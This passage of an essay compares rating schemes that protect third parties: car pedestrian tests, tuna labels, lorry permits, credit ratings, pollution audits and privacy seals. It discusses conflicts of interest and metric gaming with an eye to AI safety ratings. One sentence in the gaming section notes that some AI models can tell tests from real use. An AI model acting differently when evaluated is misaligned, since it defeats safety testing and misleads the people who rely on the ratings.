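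Avery may be right about the cars, but Euro NCAP has an interest in the argument. Pastor estimated that deaths would fall by 6% if every car in the German fleet scored 22 points, so car fronts can account for only a small part of the difference between a 40% fall and a 51% rise. The rest must come from other things, such as how often cars hit people and at what speed.

### A checkmark outside the stars

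In November 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection to its New Car Assessment Program, the American programme that inspired Euro NCAP. A 2021 law required it to include the safety of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. NHTSA adopted most of Euro NCAP's test methods, but it publishes the result as a checkmark on its website for models that score at least 21.6 out of 36 points.

This pass mark is 60%, the same as Euro NCAP's minimum for five stars from 2012. But NHTSA gives the legs half of the points, whereas Euro NCAP's original scheme gave them a third, so a car with a good bumper could earn NHTSA's checkmark even if its bonnet is dangerous. A car with full marks for the legs would have 18 of the 36 points and would need only 3.6 of the 18 head points, or 20%, to reach the pass mark of 21.6. Under Euro NCAP's original split, the same car would have needed 40% of the head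 points.

Carmakers supply the test data, which can include computer predictions backed by physical tests. NHTSA buys some of the cars to check the results. On each one, it repeats all the leg tests and runs head tests at ten spots, then corrects the carmaker's head score if the results differ.

The checkmark has no effect on a car's stars. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) confirms that the stars cover only frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. The United States has in effect introduced the kind of separate result that Euro NCAP abandoned in 2009, but with less detail. NHTSA describes the checkmark as temporary and plans to replace it with a comparative rating. The 2021 law also requires the agency to update the overall rating.

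NHTSA had planned to start with 2026 model-year cars. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. It complained that NHTSA had not yet published the test procedures, so companies could not know what to design for. It also said companies needed time to buy equipment and change their models. These were reasonable objections, and in September NHTSA postponed the programme to the 2027 model year.

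The Alliance also argued that a pass-or-fail checkmark does not help buyers compare cars and gives companies little reason to make gradual improvements. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings have advantages but replied that checkmarks had worked before. The share of vehicles that met its criteria for forward collision warnings rose from about 6% in 2011, when it introduced a checkmark for them, to 92% in 2023. For automatic braking, the share rose from less than 5% in 2017 to more than 80% of 2023 models.

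These precedents are fairly weak evidence that a rating would protect pedestrians. Crash warnings and automatic braking protect the person who buys the car, unlike a soft bonnet. Carmakers had also promised to fit automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from an American road safety institute, describes a voluntary pledge by 20 carmakers to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the checkmark.

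NHTSA published the first pedestrian results on 18 September 2026. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, reported that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had passed, but did not give the number that had failed. A yellow box on each model's page marks its result as passed, failed, pending or not submitted by the carmaker. A company with a dangerous bonnet loses little by not submitting results unless buyers care enough to treat "not submitted" as a bad sign.

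It may be a long time before a poor pedestrian result lowers an American car's star rating. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying parts of its long-term plan. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the proposal, *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), the updated ratings for crash protection and vulnerable road users, the new overall rating and the revised showroom label would all come two years later than planned. The public could comment until 16 October.

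### Rating, law, imports and brakes

American cars will now provide a useful test. If models made mainly for the United States improve over the next few years without a legal requirement, the checkmark will probably be part of the reason. If only the global models pass, carmakers are probably just getting credit in the United States for designs they developed for Europe. The 102 models that have already passed do not settle this. Many were probably good enough already, because carmakers had little time to redesign cars between the publication of the test procedures in September 2025 and the first results.

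In Europe, the effects of the rating and the law cannot be fully separated, because both applied to the same cars in the same years and used similar tests. Countries that import European designs do not provide a clean comparison either. The best evidence that the rating had its own effect is that average scores kept rising well beyond the level the law required. In the years before October 2005 when cars received separate pedestrian stars but the law did not yet apply, most cars stayed at one or two stars, which is the best evidence that a rating alone may do little.

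Automatic braking makes later injury figures even harder to interpret. The 2014 Swedish study found that cars with brakes that react to pedestrians might be involved in 60% to 70% fewer pedestrian crashes than expected. If that is even roughly right, these brakes could save many more lives than a better bonnet, so a fall in pedestrian deaths from the 2010s onward may have little to do with the head and leg tests. The rating may still deserve part of the credit, since Euro NCAP later gave points for such brakes, but governments have also moved to require them. A US rule would require them on new cars from September 2029, though NHTSA proposed in late November to postpone this to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

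Researchers can avoid part of the problem by studying only people whom a car has hit, as Pastor did, which excludes the crashes that brakes prevented. But brakes also slow many cars that still hit someone, and speed strongly affects how badly a pedestrian is hurt. To measure the bonnet's effect, a new study would need each car's speed at impact, which police reports rarely establish precisely.

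## Other ratings that protect someone other than the buyer

The effects of Europe's car rating are hard to separate from those of European law, but four other schemes, for canned tuna, refrigerators, lorries and whole companies, combine market and legal pressure in different ways. A rating that protects the buyer is a useful starting point because it can work even if nobody cares about strangers.

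### Restaurant grades, which protect the diner

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C for hygiene and having them display the grade to customers. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue came to depend more on hygiene. They also found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which made the scheme a popular example of what published ratings can achieve.

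Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute that the grades reduced illness. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Using fuller hospital data and official reports of illness, Ho and colleagues found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway once it ended. They then applied the same test to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

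This objection to the health result is convincing, but it does not show that diners ignored the grades. Even when buyers have good reason to use a rating, better scores and a shift in sales do not prove that harm has fallen.

### Dolphins and the tuna canners

The "dolphin-safe" label on canned tuna protects dolphins rather than the tuna's buyers. In the eastern tropical Pacific, dolphins often swim with large yellowfin tuna. Fishing crews looked for the dolphins, drew a net about a mile long around them and hauled in the catch, often killing dolphins. *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) cites an estimate that the US fleet killed more than 100,000 dolphins a year on average between 1960 and 1972.

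Shoppers had no selfish reason to prefer dolphin-safe tuna. If anything, it was slightly worse, because boats that avoided dolphins caught smaller fish, which are less suitable for canning.

In the late 1980s American television showed a film of dolphins dying in tuna nets, and there were calls for a boycott. In April 1990 the three largest canners in the US market announced a dolphin-safe policy, and the others quickly followed. That year Congress reserved the dolphin-safe label for tuna from fishing trips on which an onboard observer confirmed that the crew had never used dolphins to catch tuna.

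To measure the label's effect on shoppers, Teisl and colleagues used monthly sales data from 3,000 supermarkets between April 1988 and December 1995. They modelled how households divided their spending among canned tuna, other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat. In simplified form,

tuna's share = trend + effects of prices, advertising and news + *θL*,

where *L* is the fraction of the label's full effect that has arrived so far. It is 0 before April 1990 and climbs along an S-shaped curve to 1 by late 1991, since shoppers need time to notice a label and to believe it. The number *θ* is the share that tuna gains once the label has its full effect.

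Two versions of the model give estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points for *θ*, and only the larger is statistically significant at the 5% level. The film had reduced tuna's share by about 0.7 points in the three months after its release. The label therefore seems to have done little more for the canners than reverse the loss caused by the scandal.

Teisl and colleagues estimate that in September 1995 a typical household valued the labelling at only half a cent to 1.3 cents a month, or $6 million to $15 million a year for the whole country. Their method tends to understate this value. But because virtually all tuna in American shops was dolphin-safe after 1990, they could compare sales only before and after the label appeared, not between labelled and unlabelled cans. Some of the change in sales may therefore be due to the publicity or the canners' promise rather than the label. Two earlier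 studies, with only 30 months of data after the label appeared, had found no significant effect on demand.

The change at sea was much larger. Tuna fishing killed about 25,000 dolphins in 1991 and fewer than 5,000 annually later in the decade. Some of the improvement since the 1960s came before the label, because a 1972 law limited the killing and the US fleet had begun taking precautions by 1975. But the law did not apply to foreign boats, as the USDA Economic Research Service points out, and dolphins were still dying in the nets in the late 1980s.

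Foreign crews then lost their American customers almost all at once. The canners' policy shut out tuna caught with dolphins, and in February 1991 the United States banned tuna imports from Mexico, and later from 11 other countries. A crew that kept netting dolphins faced losing a whole national market, a far heavier penalty than losing a few shoppers. But *Eco-labeling and dolphin avoidance* (Hicks and Schnier, 2008) modelled where boats chose to fish and found that those trying to avoid dolphins had fewer options.

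Shoppers' concern still mattered, because the canners acted before Congress did and under the threat of a boycott. The threat worked by frightening three companies that together could change what most Americans bought. The USDA Economic Research Service concludes that labelling alone may not be enough to reach an environmental goal, but may be the best option left when the alternative is to regulate imports and start a trade dispute. In this case, a panel under the world trade agreement of the time sided with Mexico against the American import ban in September 1991, but the labelling law offered a way around the ruling.

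### Refrigerators that save the buyer money

An efficient refrigerator lowers its owner's electricity bill and also reduces pollution from power stations, which mostly harms other people. Suppose (these figures are invented) that one model uses 100 kilowatt-hours less a year than another and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner saves $15 a year. If the power station emits 40 kg less carbon dioxide as a result, and each tonne does $100 of damage, everyone else gains $4 a year. The buyer gets almost four fifths of the benefit, so even a selfish buyer may choose the cleaner model.

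Euro NCAP needed a minimum-score rule to connect pedestrian protection to something buyers wanted. Refrigerators need no such rule, because using less electricity lowers the buyer's bill and also reduces how much power stations have to generate.

In America, a mandatory label tells shoppers in detail what an appliance will cost to run, while Energy Star, a government-backed certificate, shows only whether a model has passed. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used refrigerator sales to study how buyers combine the two. The certificate may lead some buyers to consider energy use when they would otherwise have ignored it. Others may rely on the certificate instead of working through the label's more accurate figures, and may settle for a certified model when a more efficient one is on sale. Houde therefore calls the effect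 on total energy use ambiguous.

The working paper behind this study, Houde's *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2014), describes three kinds of refrigerator buyer. Some will pay a premium for certification that is much larger than their electricity savings. Others respond to electricity costs but not to the certificate, and the rest respond to neither. Houde estimates that buyers' imperfect information costs $12 to $17 for each refrigerator sold.

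The buyers who pay more than they will save may be doing so to protect other people from pollution, but they may also overestimate the savings or take the certificate as a sign that the refrigerator is well made. Sales data don't show which of these reasons led them to buy.

A certificate may discourage sellers from far exceeding its requirement. According to a working paper from E2e, a research group on energy efficiency, firms would offer more products far above the certification requirement if Energy Star did not exist, enough to raise the overall energy efficiency of the products on offer. Consumers at every income level would also be better off, because enough of them would respond to energy costs without a certificate.

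This is a model's prediction for one market, and it depends on buyers having the detailed cost label to use instead. But it fits what happened to the Citroën C4, whose pedestrian score fell to just above the five-star minimum. A certificate may still be better than nothing if it is the only information buyers see.

### Stars that decide which lorries may enter London

In London, hauliers buy the lorries, but the people most at risk from the driver's blind spots are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Since 2019 the city has rated lorries of more than 12 tonnes from zero to five stars for how much of the nearby street the driver can see directly through the windows. In a zero-star cab, the driver cannot see the head and shoulders of a person up to 1.65 metres tall standing 4.5 metres from the side of the lorry, according to Transport for London's guidance for hauliers, *Direct Vision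 Standard*.

These stars are not fully independent, because the manufacturers work them out themselves, using a method that the city's transport authority has approved. They matter because of what the authority does with them. A lorry of this size needs a permit to drive anywhere in Greater London, and the permit depends on the stars:

| Lorry's rating | March 2021 to October 2024 | Since 28 October 2024 |
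|---|---|---|
| Zero stars or unrated | Must have extra safety equipment | Must have a newer set of equipment |
| One or two stars | No extra equipment | Must have the newer set |
| Three to five stars | No extra equipment | No extra equipment |

The newer set includes a camera for the blind spot on the passenger's side, sensors that detect people beside and in front of the lorry, and an alarm that sounds when it turns left. The permit is free, but driving without it or the required equipment can bring a penalty of up to £550. Some hauliers could apply for six more months to fit the equipment (Transport for London, *World-leading Direct Vision Standard for HGVs strengthened in the capital*, 2024).

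Most of the visible change has been in equipment. By June 2022, hauliers had fitted safety equipment to more than 112,000 zero-star lorries, according to Transport for London's *New data shows vital improvements in lorry safety in London* (2022). The equipment did not improve the lorries' star ratings, which measure only the view through the windows.

The latest collision figures come from Transport for London's *Pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist deaths, and serious injuries in collisions with HGVs* (2025):

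| Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists hit by lorries | Yearly average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 17 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Seriously injured | 54 | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| Total | 71 | 48 | 49 | 35 |

From 2022 to 2024 the total averaged 44 a year, 38% less than before. Over the same period, deaths and serious injuries across all London's roads fell by only 4.5%. If the lorry total had fallen at that rate, it would have averaged about 68 a year, so the scheme may have prevented around 24 deaths and serious injuries a year. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, although the number of deaths alone is small enough for chance to matter.

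This is still an estimate by the authority that runs the scheme. London also rebuilt dangerous junctions and lowered speed limits in these years, and the comparison with all roads does not allow for changes specific to lorries, such as how many drove through the city. The counts also depend on which vehicles qualify as lorries. For 2023, Transport for London reported six deaths in October 2024, a fall of 62%, but the later table has 11 deaths and a fall of 37%. The later table uses the national government's classification of vehicles, which may explain the difference.

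The good result for 2024 is also weak evidence about the three-star minimum, which applied for only the last nine weeks of that year. Some hauliers probably fitted the new equipment early. Across all London roads, serious injuries rose by 8% in 2025, according to provisional figures in Transport for London's *London road deaths down again in 2025, but more work to do* (2026), so a further fall among people hit by lorries is far from certain.

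The rule gives lorry makers a limited reason to design better cabs. If the equipment costs £2,000 per lorry, a haulier who thinks only of costs will pay up to £2,000 more for a three-star cab than for a two-star one, but no more for a five-star cab than for a three-star one, however many lives the better view might save. *Transport Engineer*, a trade magazine, published the objection that manufacturers can't be expected to design models for individual cities, but it also reported that some were bringing out low cabs likely to suit London, such as Scania's L-series.

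European law will probably change lorry cabs more than London could. New lorry designs sold in Europe have had to meet minimum requirements for direct vision since 2026, and all new lorries must from 2029. The requirements draw on the method Loughborough University researchers developed for London. The university's *Our impact* cites an EU assessment that the standard could save more than 550 lives a year.

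London now makes hauliers pay to reduce the danger from a poor view, but it has no such rule for car buyers. *Vision Zero action plan 2* (2026), a joint plan by the city's transport authority, police and local councils, reports that SUVs in Great Britain are 14% more likely than other passenger cars to kill a person walking or cycling, and 209% more likely if the person is a child under nine. Cars on London's streets are getting larger and heavier.

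### Investors and toxic emissions

Few people check a company's toxic emissions before they buy its products, but some investors check before they invest. KLD, an American research firm, rated companies' environmental and social records for investment funds that wanted to avoid irresponsible businesses. In the early 2000s it began to rate many more companies, most of which had done nothing to prompt this.

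In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used this expansion to track several hundred firms' emissions of toxic chemicals, which American factories must report to the government. Lower emissions mainly benefit people who live near the factories, most of whom are neither customers nor shareholders.

Firms that received a poor first rating later cut their emissions more than firms with better ratings or no rating. The difference was greatest in heavily regulated industries and among firms that had cheap ways to improve, which suggests that managers weighed the costs and benefits rather than acting only out of shame. A closely regulated firm has more to fear from a bad reputation because officials may inspect it more often or delay its permits.

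The comparison with unrated firms makes it unlikely that the poorly rated ones were just following a general trend. But some of them may have had an unusually bad record when KLD first rated them, and would have improved anyway. The results also give little reason to expect firms to pay for expensive protection, because in the profit condition, the yearly value of everything that depends on a better rating, *E*, only had to exceed a small cost, *C*.

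### How much came from concern alone

The table compares the four schemes with restaurant grades.

| Scheme | Who is protected | Who sees the rating | What changed | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Diners | Higher inspection scores; effect on illness disputed | Diners' own health |
| Dolphin-safe tuna | Dolphins | Shoppers | US market closed to tuna caught with dolphins; tuna's share up by less than 1 point | Large canners and import bans |
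| Energy Star | Buyers' wallets and people harmed by pollution | Appliance buyers | Effect on total energy use ambiguous | Lower bills |
| London lorry stars | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Hauliers and the transport authority | Equipment on over 112,000 lorries; 38% fewer deaths and serious injuries | The permit |
| Company environmental ratings | People near factories | Investors | Larger emission cuts by poorly rated firms | Investors and fear of regulators |

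None of the large effects came from consumers' concern for others alone. Of the four ways a rating can raise profit, appealing to that concern has the weakest record among these ratings. The label on tuna cans is the clearest test of it. Households valued that label at around a cent a month, and its effect on sales was about as small as that would suggest. Sales of coffee with a Fair Trade label rose more, by 10%, but those shoppers paid no more for the labelled coffee.

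Concern for others arguably lies behind the other routes too, since the canners feared a boycott and London's politicians answer to voters who walk and cycle. But in those cases people act together. A voter who supports the lorry rule knows that every haulier will have to comply, whereas a shopper who pays extra for a safer product doesn't know whether other shoppers will do the same.

The cases are also not a random sample. Economists tend to study schemes that are large or have lasted, so a label that depended entirely on goodwill may have disappeared before anyone measured its effect. Other labels may have worked in markets where the data were too poor to show it. The five cases show that these well-known successes do not depend on concern alone, but they can't show that concern alone never produces a large effect.

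The tuna and lorry schemes also needed a reliable way to tell good products from bad ones. A can of dolphin-safe tuna looks like any other, and the labelling law would have been hard to enforce without observers on the boats. London could set a three-star minimum only because researchers had worked out how to score a driver's view. A rating can therefore be useful even if few buyers act on it, provided a large company or a government can base its own demands on it.

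## How rating schemes fail

London can base lorry permits on star ratings because the ratings measure the driver's view reasonably well. American pension funds and bank regulators relied on credit ratings in a similar way before 2008, but many of those ratings were badly wrong.

### Raters paid by the firms they rate

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Under the *issuer-pays* model used by the largest credit raters, the firm being rated chooses and pays the rater. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) compares this to a court case in which one side pays the judge's salary.

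Levin's Senate subcommittee investigated how the two biggest raters, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), rated securities made from bundles of home loans. Banks needed good ratings to sell these securities, partly because some investors, such as pension funds, could not hold anything below investment grade. The three largest raters doubled their annual revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion, and most of the increase came from rating complex products like these.

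The top rating, AAA, had historically meant an expected loss of less than 0.05%. By April 2010, 93% of the AAA securities that banks had issued against subprime (high-risk) mortgages in 2006 had fallen to junk, as had 91% of those from 2007. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the raters still gave investment grades to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and related securities in the first two weeks of July 2007. The subcommittee's final report called inaccurate AAA ratings a key cause of the financial crisis, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*.

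Internal emails suggest that the fees influenced the ratings. One S&P analyst complained that a new model was months late because staff had to "massage" the figures for risky mortgages "to preserve market share". But Levin also names other causes. The raters had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, and they failed to allow for widespread fraud by lenders and appraisers. A rater with no conflict of interest might have made some of the same mistakes.

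An older change at S&P isolates the effect of payment better. S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, and for part of that time Moody's was already charging issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did when only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where a conflict of interest should matter most. Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though, since a rater that works for the issuer may learn more about it.

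### Why reputation does not keep raters honest

Raters often reply that their business depends on their reputation for accuracy. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model when this is enough to keep ratings honest. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The rater announces a fee, examines the investment and proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take published ratings at face value, while others allow for the conflict of interest. The rater's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults.

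An honest bad rating earns nothing, because the issuer will not buy it. Leaving aside the rater's own errors, it will therefore call a bad investment good if

fee > probability of default × cost to its reputation.

Suppose a rater earns a $1 million fee for rating a bad investment as good, the investment has a 20% chance of defaulting, and a default would cost the rater $4 million in future business. The expected loss is $800,000, so the false rating is profitable. The loss from a default would have to exceed $5 million to keep the rater honest. Bolton and colleagues conclude that ratings are most likely to be inflated in a boom, when defaults are rarer and more investors trust ratings. By the same reasoning, a paid rating of harm to strangers could be even less reliable, because victims who cannot trace the harm to a product will not damage its rater's reputation.

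Competition between raters can make matters worse, because it lets issuers shop for a good rating. Suppose that every rater is honest but mistakes 10% of bad investments for good ones. With one rater, a bad investment has a 10% chance of a good rating. If the issuer can ask two raters whose errors are independent and publish only the better result, the chance is

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the three main raters to charge issuers in advance, whatever the result. Bolton and colleagues find that this removes the reason to inflate ratings but still lets issuers suppress bad ones, so they would also require raters to publish every rating that issuers pay for. They add that a rater that has already been paid may do careless work, so a regulator would have to oversee its methods.

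Punishing raters for inflated ratings after the fact seems to have achieved little. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies company loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. For example, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year under a $2.25 billion credit line from 2005. The more a downgrade would cost the client, the less likely the raters were to impose one. An increase of one standard deviation in this cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by 26%. The pattern stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after S&P and Moody's paid large settlements to the US government over their earlier mortgage ratings.

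The banks that made these loans evidently knew about the bias, because they charged higher interest where the bias was likely to be greater. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and the funds that bought them seemed less aware of the problem. Large companies that buy AI might similarly recognize a biased rating that misleads individual subscribers.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 it has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for work that would have cost roughly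 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
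- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end the researchers had a sample of them back-checked too. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

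The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Part of the estimated reduction is due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

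The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest audits helped the plants' neighbours only where a plant had reason to fear punishment.

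### Seals that attract the wrong firms

When ratings are voluntary, the firms that apply may be the ones that least deserve a good result, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. A dubious website may gain a lot from a seal of approval that is easy to get, while a famous one gains little.

A seal is evidence that a website is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this for two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, on about half a million popular websites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

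| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so visitors should have treated it as a mild warning. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type. BBBOnLine's better result is based on only three untrustworthy sites and is not statistically significant.

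TRUSTe seems to have attracted worse sites as it grew. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites that had its seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006. These figures are approximate, because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. They fit his suggestion that reputable early members give a seal a good name, and worse sites can then profit from it until the public notices.

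TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. Its standards also covered privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor looked mainly for junk mail and harmful software. A site could therefore meet TRUSTe's rules and still fail Edelman's test, though visitors probably did not make that distinction.

Stronger grounds for doubt came later, when the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. The final order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe also paid $200,000, and its chief executive called the problems isolated, according to *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014).

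Both seal programmes charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so payment alone cannot explain why one did worse. Edelman points to how they handled applications. TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' assessments of themselves, while BBBOnLine checked sites in detail itself and required them to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. This stricter process left BBBOnLine with a backlog of applicants and only 631 certificates issued, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

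### Effort goes to whatever is scored

Even an honest rating that covers every firm can measure the wrong thing. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee who divides effort between several tasks. If the employer can measure only one task and pays for results on it, the employee will neglect the others. Teachers who earn bonuses for test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

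A more direct problem is *gaming*, which means improving the test result without improving what the test is meant to measure. In the early 1990s, for example, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who thought the adjustment too small could protect a good score by turning away the sickest patients.

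*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere. It found that surgeons and hospitals did select their patients in this way. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. A surgeon's score covered only people who had surgery, so it could improve when surgeons refused to operate on some patients, even if those patients were harmed.

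Euro NCAP has a milder version of this problem. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, van Ratingen told Smy that crash tests had mostly used a single speed and a single overlap between the car and the obstacle. Carmakers are tempted to design for that one case and ignore others, which he called "the downside of Euro NCAP".

Euro NCAP's 2026 rules for crash-avoidance technology therefore define a range of speeds and situations, and testers may choose any combination within it. If they try three of 20 possible combinations, a car tuned for only one will face at least two it wasn't tuned for. Testers also now drive cars on public roads to see whether they read speed signs correctly. From 2029 they will test other driver aids over long distances. Van Ratingen expects crash tests to move towards ranges as well.

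He did not say how much single-point tests have reduced protection. The problem may be worse for AI, since some models can distinguish tests from real use.

### Raters who contradict each other

Investors can choose from many ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct, but these ratings often disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) compared six raters, including KLD, whose low ratings prompted some firms to cut toxic emissions. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.54, one rater's scores account for only about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in another's. By comparison, the correlation between Moody's and S&P's credit ratings is above 0.9.

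Berg and colleagues trace 56% of the disagreement between raters to measuring the same quality in different ways, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% arises because raters cover different topics. Only 6% arises because they weight topics differently, so letting investors choose their own weights would resolve very little of the disagreement. Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who thought well of a company overall tended to score it well on individual topics, which suggests that some scores partly reflect the rater's general impression of the company.

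When raters disagree, developers gain less from protecting people who are not their customers. A developer might pay for safeguards that raise its grade with one rater but not with another, so fewer buyers would see a difference. A careless rival could advertise its most favorable rating.

Raters can agree and still be wrong. In April 2007 both Moody's and S&P gave AAA ratings to the safest parts of a security called Vertical, although an S&P analyst had written that such deals were "likely not to perform". Both agencies downgraded Vertical six months later.

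### Design rules and the evidence for them

**Independent funding.** The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when they don't depend on the firms they audit. It tested four changes together, so it cannot isolate the effect of central payment. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses caused part of the effect. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors standard practice in 2015.

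Ratings may still be biased when their users pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors favour what those investors want to hear, although scrutiny by sophisticated shareholders reduces the bias. The money should come from someone with no stake in the result, and it has to cover the cost of doing the work properly, which the plants' fees in Gujarat often did not.

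The evidence for compulsory or uninvited testing is moderate. Edelman's comparison shows what can happen when firms volunteer for a seal, but he did not observe the same seal under compulsory rules. Bolton and colleagues' case for publishing every result is theoretical. Euro NCAP covers nearly all new cars sold in Europe, which shows that a rater can reach almost a whole market.

A legal requirement may not be enough if nobody enforces it. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit report, although the penalty could be closure. Under the old system, the plants that didn't submit seem to have included some of the dirtiest. A rater that publishes "not submitted" beside a firm's name should probably also count it as a bad result in the firm's overall grade.

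**Varied and unannounced tests.** The case for these tests rests more on logic than on evidence. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run their filters on the day of the visit, while the back-checks came without warning. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system later reported more accurately at such plants, but Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Euro NCAP's new tests are too recent for anyone to have compared their results with injuries. Surprise tests can also be unfair to firms that need years to design a product, so it helps to announce the range of possible tests early and keep secret only which ones will be used.

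Several cases support checking ratings against real outcomes, though none tests this rule directly. Edelman discovered the problem with TRUSTe's seal by examining how certified sites treated their visitors, and German crash records showed that pedestrian points were worth having. For mortgage securities, the decisive check was a wave of defaults, which came too late for investors. Raters therefore need early signs of harm as well as final results.

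Ratings also have to count outcomes for people the rated firm would prefer to leave out. New York and Pennsylvania used a solid measure, deaths, but counted them only among patients who had surgery. A rating of AI developers that counted only subscribers' complaints would also leave out fraud victims who aren't subscribers.

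## AI safety ratings in 2026 and whom they protect

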